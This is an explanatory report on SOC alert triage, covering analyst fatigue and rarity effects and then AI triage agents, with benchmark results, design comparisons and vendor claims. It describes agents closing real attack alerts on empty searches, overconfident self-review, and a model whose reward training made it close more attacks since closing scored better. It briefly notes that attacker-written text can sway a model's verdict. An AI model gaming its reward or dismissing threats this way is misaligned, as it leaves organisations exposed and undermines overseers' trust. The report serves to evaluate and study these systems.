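Layman and Roden found that the group with more false alarms was 40% slower and had 47% lower precision, which is the share of alarms the group called true that really were. They found no significant difference between the groups in the share of true alarms that people recognised.

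The drop in precision could be due entirely to the higher proportion of false alarms. Suppose someone recognises 80% of true alarms and mistakes 20% of false ones for true. With 25 alarms of each kind, this person picks out 20 true alarms and five false ones, a precision of 80%. With seven true and 43 false, the same person picks out about 5.6 true alarms and 8.6 false ones, so precision falls by about half, to 39%, with no change in judgement.

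So the experiment gives little support to the idea that false alarms make people dismiss true ones. It can't rule the idea out either, because seven true alarms per person is a weak test and 16 minutes is hardly long enough to become cynical. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on this research, even suggests that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms, because these teach them what normal activity looks like. That belief rests partly on personal experience, but it may well be right about an analyst who still reads each alert.

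### Missing attacks because they are rare

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare than when it is common, even if they are trying hard. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It differs from distrust because it can occur even when people still trust the detector.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018) used email to test whether people miss more attacks when attacks are rare. Each participant handled 300 messages, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so going from 2% to 1% reduces accuracy about as much as going from 20% to 10%.

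The antivirus company Kaspersky points out that the experiment had only 33 participants, all of them students. If the three groups were equal in size, the result for the 1% rate is based on just 11 people and 33 attacks. The students were also handling mail, whereas a SOC analyst opens an alert because software has already flagged something as suspicious. The direction of the effect is credible, but its size is not a sound basis for predicting what a SOC will miss.

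The two experiments don't contradict each other, because even in Layman and Roden's condition with fewer true alarms, 14% of alarms were true, well above the 1% and 5% rates in the email experiment.

Sawyer and Hancock also conclude that the more attacks software stops by itself, the rarer the remaining ones become and the more likely people are to miss them. Automatic blocking makes attacks rarer in the employer's queue, but ranking more than makes up for this, because 13% of the alerts that analysts open are true. A good ranking therefore probably improves the analysts' judgement as well as saving them time.

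### Tiredness over a shift

*Cyber Vigilance* describes an experiment in which people searched simulated internet traffic for signs of attack. Their detection got worse over the session, which lasted only 40 minutes. They were also worse at finding attacks when attacks were rarer and when items arrived faster, and they reported a high mental workload.

The decline would not necessarily be far worse for analysts who spend seven hours a day on alerts, because the participants did a different task. They watched a stream of data, which a detector does in a modern SOC. Triage involves searching logs and phoning people, and experiments on tasks that require judgement have found the decline less consistently.

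The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports a larger study of a task closer to triage, in which 148 participants investigated two alerts, some by hand and some with an AI product from Dropzone AI. Those working by hand covered 29% fewer of the expected steps in the second investigation than in the first, and their notes on each step were 27% shorter.

The Cloud Security Alliance attributes this to fatigue, but analysts did only two investigations, which is less than a shift's work. One alert concerned a publicly accessible storage folder and the other a failed login. The second investigation may have been harder, since the group with AI help also covered 16% fewer steps in it. The accuracy of analysts working without AI fell only from 68% to 63%, so analysts' notes may deteriorate well before their verdicts do.

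### Whether fewer alerts would solve it

Vendors often sell a shorter queue as the cure for alert fatigue. If the software removes only false alerts, analysts have more time for each remaining alert and gradually gain more reason to take alerts seriously. The software might also slow the pace of alerts, which mattered in the vigilance experiment.

The rarity of real attacks is harder to fix. At the supercomputing centre, where about 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks, deleting nine out of ten false alerts would still leave the true share below 0.1%, far under the 1% at which Sawyer and Hancock's students did worst. Even where the overall share is higher, as at the employer, one kind of alert may be real only once in 500 times. An analyst who spends all morning on such alerts still faces rare targets, even if the rest of the queue contains few false alerts.

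Hiding alerts at random or closing old ones would save time but leave the share of true alerts in the queue unchanged. A team that buys a product to "reduce alerts by 80%" should therefore ask how many true alerts the product removes.

### Retiring rules and merging alerts

*SAIBERSOC* (2020) tested a set of rules that produced slightly fewer irrelevant alerts. The researchers injected artificial attacks into a SOC's systems and had 124 students act as analysts. Half the students used the new rules, which left the alerts about the attacks unchanged. The researchers expected this to help students identify an attack but not investigate it afterwards, and performance did differ between the two configurations.

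The 3/n limit used for automatic blocks can also help an employer decide when to retire a rule. Here, n is the number of the rule's alerts that analysts opened and found to be false. After about 80 false alerts and no true ones, there is fair evidence that the rule's alerts are less likely to be real than an alert at the employer's cut-off (3.8%), so the employer can move them below it.

Deleting the rule would require much stronger evidence. If opening an alert costs $15 and opening a real one prevents $20,000 of damage, an alert is worth opening whenever the probability that it is real exceeds 0.075%. It would take 4,000 false alerts in a row to show that a rule falls below that threshold. Most noisy rules should therefore be moved down the queue rather than deleted.

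Teams often add an exception instead, such as ignoring the clerk's foreign sign-ins during a holiday. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate in detection rule repositories and stay there. The clerk's exception should expire on the day the clerk gets back, so that an intruder can't use it after the holiday.

Merging related alerts into one case gives the analyst useful evidence. Kersten and colleagues found that interns recognised the JA3 alert as part of an attack when they checked for other alerts on the same machines and found one about a known backdoor. That supports showing both alerts together, though the experiment tested a habit of looking for related alerts, not software that merges them.

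### Written reasons and a fixed list of checks

A SOC can also require analysts to write down why they closed an alert, but the explanations may often be disappointing. Moosmann and colleagues collected such explanations, and only 22 of the 72 decisions (31%) had both the right verdict and a technically accurate explanation. The table shows how many of the 12 analysts managed each.

| Case | Classed as | Right verdict | Accurate explanation |
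|---|---|---|---|
| Scan by the company's own scanner | False | 12 | 8 |
| Unusual traffic from developers | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection check | False | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi device resending data | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, already quarantined | True | 10 | 4 |

(The explanations in the table add up to 23, one more than the total that the researchers give.)

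Eleven analysts knew the developers' traffic was harmless, but only one could say why, and some admitted that it had just felt normal. That kind of intuition fails when an intruder's traffic also feels normal. Other explanations only repeated the name of the alert, and one read "action was prevented, it is OK".

Some of the analysts may have understood more than they wrote, since they weren't used to writing free-text explanations and had no incentive to write good ones. Twelve people at one SOC are also too few to show what analysts elsewhere would do. Still, neither experience nor confidence predicted a good explanation. The best performers compared several fields in the logs and checked them against the company's list of devices. Much of the information that others called missing was in the logs or on that list, so one simple improvement is to show a device's role and owner on the alert.

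Free-text reasons are not enough by themselves. All ten interns in the Dutch experiment had to justify each verdict in plain English, but five of them also followed a fixed process for gathering evidence. Applied to the clerk's sign-in, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Check whether the rule is specific to an attack, how old it is, and whether the account is within the SOC's remit.
2. Look up how earlier alerts of this kind turned out, and what other alerts involve the same account or machine.
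3. Read the related logs and find out what the account normally does.
4. Establish what the attacker would have wanted, whether it worked, and how much it would matter.

The process leaves the verdict to the analysts. Its main benefit is that it keeps them from stopping at the first reassuring fact. One intern who stopped there dismissed an attack because it involved fewer than 50 packets, a limit that came from an unrelated kind of alert.

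Interns who followed the process wrongly dismissed 5 of 44 alerts worth escalating, or 11%. The others dismissed 15 of 44, or 34%. On harmless alerts, each group made three mistakes in 56. These are the most useful of the study's results, but Kersten and colleagues didn't assign the groups at random. The first five interns recruited got the process and extra training, and the next five got neither. Results also varied widely between interns. Without the process, one intern missed one of nine attack alerts and another missed five of eight.

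The experiment didn't measure how much time the process takes. If it raised the employer's average from 15 minutes an alert to 20, the analysts would open 210 alerts a day, about 32 of them true. At the rate of the interns who followed the process, they would dismiss four of the true alerts and recognise 28. Working faster without the process, they would open 36 true alerts but dismiss 12 and recognise only 24. The employer's analysts actually dismissed four out of 36 at 15 minutes each, which matches the interns who followed the process. That record would be hard to maintain if analysts started skipping steps.

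### Planted alerts with feedback

If analysts miss attacks because attacks are rare, a SOC can plant realistic test alerts so that analysts see apparent attacks more often. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. As soon as the analyst gives a verdict, the system should reveal that the alert was a test and whether the verdict was right. Analysts seldom get such feedback on real alerts, because the attacks they miss may never be discovered.

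For the employer, 20 planted alerts a day would raise the share of attacks, real or planted, among the 280 opened alerts from 13% to about 20%. They would take five hours of analysts' time and replace the 20 lowest-ranked alerts, about one of which is true. To be worthwhile, the planted alerts would therefore have to prevent analysts from dismissing more than one of the four true alerts they now dismiss each day. They might do so, but it isn't certain. A team that sees one real attack a month has much more to gain, and could start with a handful of planted alerts for the rules that analysts trust least.

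The email experiment supports the principle, since people did better when attacks were more common. However, it compared different people at different attack rates and didn't test whether planting attacks helps anyone detect real ones. Planted attacks must also look like real ones in every respect, or analysts will learn to spot them as tests. They can also help estimate how many attacks a SOC misses, but that needs a different design.

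### Second readers and rotation

A second analyst can recheck alerts that the first one closed. The employer's analysts close at least 230 alerts a day, and rechecking them at five minutes each would take nearly three shifts. If the two analysts' mistakes were independent, the second would catch 89% of the four wrong dismissals each day, or between three and four. If analysts spent those three shifts on more alerts from the queue instead, they would find two or three genuine alerts.

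The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. Two interns who had learned from the same false alarms both dismissed the same JA3 alert. The employer would do better to re-read a selection of closed alerts, such as those with high risk scores or those on accounts that can move money. The second reader should see the evidence before the first reader's verdict, and ideally come from a different team or shift.

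Rotation means moving analysts between triage and other work, such as improving rules, before they tire. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from the vigilance experiment and from research at Edith Cowan University in Australia, where Guidetti recorded the brain activity of network defenders during two versions of a simulated security task. He concluded that prolonged monitoring strains defenders. But he also linked patterns of brain activity to whether they got better or worse at detecting threats over time, so decline isn't inevitable. An employer can test rotation with little effort by comparing how well analysts handle planted alerts in the first and last hours of a shift.

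### Signs that analysts have stopped looking

The clearest sign that analysts are becoming less careful is a falling time per alert, especially late in a shift, and a SOC can notice it before discovering a missed attack. Analysts might also be working faster because they have better tools or easier alerts, so the SOC should compare alerts from the same rule. If foreign sign-in alerts took six minutes each in March and take 40 seconds in June, someone should check whether analysts still look up travel plans.

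Bulk closures are another sign. An analyst may sensibly close 40 alerts in a minute if they all come from the same backup job, but if the alerts are about different accounts, nobody investigated them. Ndichu and colleagues describe related habits that analysts adopt under a steady stream of worthless alerts, including blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the tool's score. All of these create blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit.

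Analysts' notes can also show signs of skipped checks, such as identical wording on unrelated alerts or notes that only repeat the alert's name. Length is a weaker sign, and it stops being useful once analysts know that someone is counting words. A supervisor could instead pick ten closed alerts a week and check whether each note contains a fact that would have been different if the attack had been real. For the clerk's sign-in, "user travelling, confirmed by phone" is such a fact, unlike "looks normal".

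## Letting an AI agent investigate and close alerts

An AI triage agent is a language model with search tools that investigates an alert and then closes it or passes it to an analyst. It makes much the same checks as a Tier 1 analyst, usually within a few minutes, and it doesn't tire over a shift. An organisation can have the agent prepare cases for analysts, who still make every decision. Letting it close alerts that no person will see saves far more time but is also much riskier.

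### One alert, step by step

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe an agent they built while working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. It uses gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, so the SOC's data never leaves its own network. In November 2025 an alert reported that a machine at the university was in contact with a server linked to a backdoor called SteamCleanup. The agent investigated as follows:

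1. It searched one SIEM for traffic between the two addresses and found repeated connections.
2. It looked up the server on VirusTotal, a site that collects verdicts from antivirus products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the domain name and none flagged the address.
3. It searched a second SIEM for the internal address behind the one in the alert.
4. It searched the log of address assignments for the device that held that address at the time.
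5. It looked up the device's owner in the university's directory.
6. It wrote a report for the analyst, which concluded that the device was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

The model reads the alert and requests a search. A program runs the search and adds the result to what the model has read, and the model requests further searches in the same way until it gives a verdict. It chooses each search during the investigation rather than following a sequence written in advance, the way a playbook does.

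The three researchers tested their agent on eight tickets that two of them also handled by hand. They put the time saved at about 40%, although their times add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving of 36%. The saving was 56% when the researcher had already done the ticket by hand, but only 4% when the researcher used the agent first. Counting only first attempts, the average was 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, though these were on different tickets.

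For the payroll clerk's sign-in, an agent could look up earlier sign-ins, recent mail and the travel calendar within seconds. But it can also investigate too early. If it checks at 03:13 what the account did after the sign-in, it finds nothing, because the intruder doesn't create the mail rule until 03:20. An agent that closes alerts this quickly has to reopen an alert when a new one arrives on the same account.

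### The case for reading every alert

If software can investigate every alert, a security team doesn't need a priority cut-off. SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026) reports that Mike Nichols of Elastic, which sells a SIEM, considers "Alert Zero" the defining goal for a modern SOC. He uses the term to mean that only validated threats reach analysts. CrowdStrike offers something similar for endpoint alerts, with an agent that evaluates each new one, gives a verdict and recommends an action.

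The employer's numbers make an agent attractive. Having analysts open all 4,050 alerts in the queue would take 145 shifts and cost about $61,000 a day. An agent that costs 11 cents an alert, as one of the more expensive designs below does, could read them all for about $450. It would investigate the 17 true alerts below the cut-off that analysts don't open now, and it would send analysts only cases with evidence attached. The employer would also depend much less on its ranking.

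An agent can read every alert, but a true alert that it wrongly closes is missed, just like one that nobody opens. The employer's cut-off hides 17 of 53 true alerts, or 32%. An agent that closes more than 32% of true alerts would therefore miss more of them than the present ranking does.

### Five common designs

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues measured this with a test called ALERT-BENCH in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They replayed four days of logs from one of the AIT test networks, a family that Uetz and colleagues also used, through a working SIEM. They then sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. An agent receives one alert at a time and must decide what to search for.

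They compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with the same search tools and the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and gives a verdict | 91 (40%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, each guided by the last result | 116 (52%) |
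| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its verdict | 158 (70%) |

Even the best agent design closed a larger share of attack alerts than the employer's priority cut-off hides from analysts. The simplest design was also the cheapest, and the worst design processed more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest.

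The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that the activity was harmless. When none of ReAct's searches returned a record, it closed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong field. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 wrong closures followed investigations that found no records. Some of those attacks may have left few traces, so the empty searches may not have caused every mistake. But no design checked whether it had searched enough before closing an alert.

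This habit could go unnoticed because an agent that closes an alert after finding nothing is usually right. Investigations that found nothing also led to 937 correct closures.

Self-review made verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts when it reviewed its own work, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, it had retrieved no new information and had only reinterpreted what it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine's review raised its false escalations from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification's review reduced the number of real attacks it caught from 121 to 67.

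The designs often missed different attacks, and only 26 attack alerts were missed by all five. A SOC that ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them did would miss those 26, or 12% of the attack alerts. It would also escalate 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (14%), which at the employer would mean about 560 false alerts a day.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer model might well do better.

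### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to build AIDA, which divides an investigation among three roles. An investigator gathers evidence and must commit to a verdict. A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A judge then decides, or sends the investigator back for specific missing evidence. Closing an alert requires either a positive reason to think the activity is harmless or a sufficiently complete search.

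In one case, the investigator saw seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes and concluded with 95% confidence that an intruder was using a script. The challenger pointed out that all seven came from one internal address, with no failed attempts, as happens when a mail program keeps reconnecting. The judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The escalation rate is high because 18% of the alerts in the test belong to the attack. Of the 230 escalations, 12 were false.

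The test is much easier than it looks, though. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 are for web reconnaissance, in which the attacker probes a website for hidden pages and weak spots. Two rules about failed web requests produced all 220, and neither fired on anything harmless in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would miss only five attack alerts and raise no false ones, beating AIDA on both counts without any investigation. On a real network, harmless causes such as broken links and badly written programs also set off such rules.

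The other five attack alerts were three scans for open services and two cases of someone gaining administrator rights. AIDA closed four of the five, including at least one of the administrator cases. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but an analyst would want to hear about an intruder with administrator rights.

The challenger and judge also probably don't account for the improvement. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone caught 50, as many as the full design did. The other two roles reduced false escalations from five to one. In the main test, the judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of them escalations of harmless alerts.

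The investigator's instructions probably explain more. They tell it that closing an alert is the higher-stakes decision, that a search that finds nothing doesn't show the activity is harmless, and that an alert may be the only evidence of reconnaissance. The last instruction fits this test very closely. Still, an organisation can give any agent such instructions, and the investigator alone processed less than a fifth as much text as the full design.

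AIDA missed one of about 20 attack alerts in a second simulated attack with more varied steps. Changing the model affected its results more than changing the attack did. With Qwen3.5, a small model that anyone can download, AIDA caught as many attack alerts as with GPT-4.1. It caught 61% with the much larger GPT-OSS and only 9% with the smallest version of Llama 3.1. A SOC therefore has to repeat its tests whenever it or its vendor changes the model.

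*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) also divided the work between several agents and tested them on alerts from working SOCs. On alerts that needed action, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.66 to 0.78. The median time per alert rose from 45 seconds to two and a half minutes. A reader can't tell from the F1 score alone how many of the alerts that needed action the agents closed.

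### What a low miss rate costs

Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, reports an even lower miss rate for its own agent. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, took 129 patterns from past incidents and replayed variations of them in test cloud accounts, which gave 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent missed 14 of the attacks, or 2.9%. It also passed on 85 of the false alarms, or 27%. (Its results by type of attack imply about 100.)

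Begimher and colleagues compare this with human analysts, who they say detect 85 to 90% of attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from SOCs' operational data, not from the same cases.

The agent could reach the right verdict without understanding the attack. On average, it found only 42% of the facts that security engineers expected a good investigation to add to the alert. An analyst who takes over such a case still has much of the investigation to do.

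The next table applies three agents' error rates to the employer's queue. Those rates come from simulated attacks and would change on a real network.

| Arrangement | True alerts closed or unopened | False alerts for analysts | All alerts for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, cut-off at 280 | 17 | 244 | 280 |
| Direct-Prompt | 21 | 4 | 36 |
| AIDA | 2 | 47 | 98 |
| Amazon's agent | 2 | 1,065 | 1,116 |

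Amazon's agent misses hardly any attacks, but it would pass the employer's analysts four times as many alerts as they can open, so they would again have to rank the alerts and set a cut-off. The agent passed on a quarter of the false alarms in Amazon's test. That was manageable because false alarms made up only 40% of the cases, but they make up almost 99% of the employer's queue.

### Limiting what the model may close

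For the simulated company described earlier, Canale counted attack cases instead of alerts and treated a case as lost only if the model had closed every alert in it.

The results were still poor. Gemini 4, a recent Google model, cut false positives from 33 a day to about three, but it lost 12 of the 39 attack cases the detectors had found (31%). A smaller Gemini model removed slightly more false positives but lost 17 cases (44%). Both models misjudged real evidence rather than inventing it, since every event they cited was in the alert's data.

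Canale's remedy is a fixed policy, written in ordinary code, that decides what the model may close:

1. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts.
2. Any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes straight to analysts.
3. The model investigates the rest and may close an alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.

Canale combined this policy with detectors that link signals across systems and tested the combination on three simulated worlds. The detectors found 127 attack cases, 102 of which reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Whether the other 25 reached analysts depended on the model. Gemini 4 missed none of them and reduced false positives from 18 to 6 a day.

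With zero cases lost out of 25, the true loss rate could still be as high as 12% by the 3/n rule. When Canale generated three new worlds after settling the design, the model lost four cases. Gemini 4 had also closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity in the first three worlds, and those attacks were not lost only because each had raised another alert that stayed open. A SOC where attacks typically raise a single alert would not have that protection.

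No policy on closing alerts can catch an attack that raised no alert. The whole system found 88% of cases involving familiar types of attack, but 14 of 81 (17%) involving types that were unknown when the rules were tuned.

A confidence limit also works only if the stated confidence reflects how likely the answer is to be correct. After Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts, the model's stated confidence was 0.9 on every answer, so the limit held back none of them.

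Further training by trial and error made that model wrongly close more alerts about real attacks. For unfamiliar types of attack, the share it closed rose in all six training runs, from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale set the rewards for this training and presents them as a likely but unproven explanation. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing a real one. Sending an alert for review gained half a point if it was real and nothing if it was false. If p is the probability that the alert is real, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and reviewing earns 0.5p, so closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 40%. On the employer's earlier assumptions, though, an alert is worth an analyst's time whenever p is above 0.075%.

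Some products have similar limits. Elastic's agent, for example, closes alerts automatically only if the customer turns that feature on, and then only when it classifies an alert as false with a confidence above the customer's threshold. Elastic suggests first comparing the agent's notes with what analysts would have done. It also advises against using a language model for any check that an ordinary query can settle, such as whether a port scan came from the company's own scanner, because a query is cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

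Fixed limits matter for another reason too, which is that attackers can write text that sways a model's verdict.

### Microsoft's randomised trial

When an analyst reviews the agent's verdicts, the result also depends on how those verdicts influence the analyst. The best evidence comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. The agent classifies emails that employees have reported as suspicious, and the product closes those classified as harmless.

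Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft and assigned them at random to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails, with pay that rewarded speed and accuracy. The 52 people in the control group got the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, and the emails it classified as malicious came first. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but without the verdicts.

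The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for the analysts to catch. He gave ten malicious emails a "not malicious" verdict with a plausible explanation, and five harmless emails a "malicious" verdict. Each analyst got one mistake of each kind.

If analysts read only the emails the agent classifies as malicious, they find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of that gain comes from not having to read the other emails, and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

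The figure of 6.5 assumes that the agent never errs. Eleven malicious emails are far too few to show that, since an agent that misses a fifth of malicious emails would still have about a 9% chance of getting all 11 right. Bono also calculated a gain of 3.1 times for an agent with 80% precision and 80% recall, in a queue where 20% of emails are malicious. He writes that those rates match Microsoft's measurements on large random samples. At 80% recall, the product was closing about one in five malicious emails at the time.

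With an 80% agent, analysts' precision rose from 0.42 to 0.88, while recall fell from 0.79 to 0.70. After adjusting for differences in experience between the groups, Bono estimates the fall at four points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the gains came without a loss of protection. But a trial of this size can't rule out a fall of ten points.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) also reports gains from Dropzone AI's product. In simulated scenarios, analysts who used it were 45 to 61% faster and 22 to 29% more accurate.

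The planted mistakes are the most informative part of Bono's trial. The table gives the share of analysts whose verdict matched the agent's. The control group never saw the agent's verdict, so its share is how often analysts reach the same verdict unaided.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong (planted) | 54% | 48% |
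| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong (planted) | 46% | 17% |

A "malicious" verdict made little difference. Analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails, so they weren't simply approving what the agent flagged. But when the agent wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email too, compared with 17% of the control group. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough.

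The verdict may not explain the whole 29-point difference. Analysts who saw the verdicts met the planted miss after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, so the prevalence effect may have contributed. Comparing them with the group that had the same order without verdicts could separate the two effects, but Bono's published comparison uses only the control group. It also relies on one planted miss per analyst, which about 26 of 56 people in one group and nine of 52 in the other failed to catch.

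### Whether to show analysts the verdict

Bono takes the result as support for letting the agent close what it judges harmless. If analysts mostly agree with the agent, their review takes a lot of time and adds little. The same numbers support hiding the agent's verdict from whoever reviews those emails, since people who didn't see it caught 83% of the malicious ones.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 120 are malicious, which is about the share in Bono's sample. If the agent has 80% precision and recall, it clears 880 emails, 24 of which are malicious. The table applies the analysts' rates from the trial to those 880 emails, at roughly a minute per email.

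| Review of the 880 cleared emails | Malicious emails still missed | Harmless emails called malicious | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 | 0 hours |
| By analysts who see the verdict | 11 | 120 | 12 hours |
| By analysts who don't see it | 4 | 300 | 14 hours |

Even analysts who see the agent's verdict catch more than half of its misses, so "adds little" is too strong. But Bono has a point about the time review takes. Analysts who don't see the verdict call about a third of harmless emails malicious, and clearing up those 300 mistakes would take 75 hours if each took 15 minutes. Reviewing everything without the verdict would probably take more time than the agent saved.

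A reasonable compromise is a blind review of some of the alerts the agent handles, in which an analyst records a verdict before seeing the agent's. Alerts about the payroll department's email are an obvious candidate, since one convincing message there can redirect a month's salaries. An organisation shouldn't show analysts a "harmless" verdict, have them confirm it and count that as an independent check.

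### Why agreement with analysts isn't accuracy

Vendors often report how frequently their agent agrees with analysts, a measure with the same weakness as overall accuracy. A program that closed all 4,080 of the employer's alerts without reading them would be correct on 98% of them but miss all 80 true ones.

Closing all 4,050 alerts left in the queue after the automatic blocks would be correct 98.7% of the time. At the error rates in the earlier table, AIDA would be correct 98.8% of the time and close two true alerts, while Direct-Prompt would be correct 99.4% of the time and close 21. A buyer who compared the agents on accuracy alone would choose Direct-Prompt, which would miss about ten times as many attacks.

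Analysts are also an imperfect standard. The employer's analysts wrongly dismiss four of the 36 true alerts they open, and an agent that agreed with them every time would dismiss the same four. Some agents learn from analysts' past decisions. Elastic's agent looks up how analysts closed cases from the same rule over the past 30 days before it judges a new one. This gives it local knowledge, such as the purpose of an odd-looking server, but can also pass on the analysts' bad habits. If analysts see the agent's verdict before they give their own, automation bias raises agreement further. In Bono's trial, showing the verdict increased agreement on harmless emails from 65% to 86%.

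The highest published rate of agreement with human analysts is 99.7%, reported by the security company Stellar Cyber. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* describes 124 days of customer trials covering 138,475 alerts. Stellar Cyber calls the study independent, though the data come from reports that customers submitted at the end of their trials. The company says it trained the software's models on phishing patterns, so the results may not apply to other kinds of alert.

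According to the announcement, the software closed 64% of the 138,475 alerts as false positives, which would be about 88,600. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* gives the count as 8,047 and describes it as 64% of the verdicts the software issued. Another 1,875 alerts went to analysts as real threats. That implies about 12,600 verdicts in total, of which 1,875 is 15%, matching the announcement's other percentage. So the software apparently gave a verdict on only about 9% of the alerts. Neither article explains what happened to the other 126,000.

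If the 99.7% refers to those 12,600 verdicts, the software and the analysts disagreed on about 38 alerts. Even if all 38 were real attacks that the software closed, it would have missed only about 2% of real attacks, a very good result. If the 99.7% refers to all 138,475 alerts, they disagreed on about 415, and closing every alert would have scored 98.6%. The announcement doesn't make clear which reading is correct, or whether the analysts saw the software's verdicts before giving their own.

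CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports more detail. On a held-out set of real alerts from Windows computers, its model could close 64.8% of false positives at a precision of 98%, meaning that 98% of the alerts it closed were false positives. That precision is hard to judge without knowing what share of all the test alerts were false positives. It would be impressive if the share were half. In the employer's queue, it would be slightly worse than closing every alert unread, because slightly more than 98% of the alerts there are false positives.

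A buyer should ask how many alerts known to be attacks the agent was given and how many of those it closed. Someone other than the agent, preferably someone who hadn't seen its verdicts, should have determined which alerts were attacks.

### Starting below the cut-off

An agent can most safely work alone on alerts that no analyst would have opened. The employer leaves 3,770 alerts below its cut-off each day, 17 of them true. If the agent wrongly closes one of those 17, nothing more is lost, because no analyst would have seen it anyway.

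Even Direct-Prompt, which misses 40% of attacks, would be useful there. At its ALERT-BENCH rates, it would pass on ten of the 17 true alerts and about four false ones. Analysts would spend three and a half hours on those 14 alerts instead of opening the 14 lowest-ranked alerts they open now, which contain about half a true alert on average. They would see more than nine additional true alerts a day. The gain might be smaller in practice, because low-ranked alerts tend to come with less evidence.

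An agent that escalates as readily as Amazon's wouldn't work here, since it would pass on about 1,000 false alerts. The employer should cap the number of alerts the agent may escalate each day and have it rank them.

The records should show which alerts the agent closed, so that nobody mistakes its verdicts for an analyst's or trains a ranking model on them. Before the agent closes any alerts above the cut-off for analyst review, the employer needs to know how many attacks it misses on the employer's own network. Measuring this requires people to audit a random sample of the agent's closures without seeing its reasons.

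## Estimating the attacks that were missed

The employer's records for an ordinary day contain 59 confirmed attack alerts, 27 that the software blocked and 32 that analysts recognised. The records show no misses, because 17 true alerts fell below the cut-off and never got a verdict, and analysts wrongly dismissed another four. A manager who calculated recall from these records would get 59 out of 59, or 100%, when the real figure is 59 of the 80 true alerts, or 74%. Nobody in a real SOC would know that these 21 alerts were true, so the organisation has to estimate how many it missed.

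### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. Doctors mostly do the definitive test, such as a biopsy, on patients with abnormal screening results, so they rarely learn whom the screening missed. The resulting error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) explains the correction with an invented example. Of 500 people who have a scan for cancer, 100 have an abnormal result. Biopsies on 75 of those 100 find 50 cancers. Another 40 people have a biopsy despite a normal scan, and five of them have cancer. Among only the people who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

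But the 40 people stand for all 400 with a normal scan, so their five cancers stand for 50. Scaling up the other group's 50 cancers in the same way gives about 67. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

A SOC that never opens alerts below its cut-off has no sample from which to estimate how many attacks it missed. It has to open some of those alerts, chosen at random. If analysts pick the ones that look odd, the sample will contain a higher proportion of attacks than the rest of the queue, and scaling it up will overestimate the number missed.

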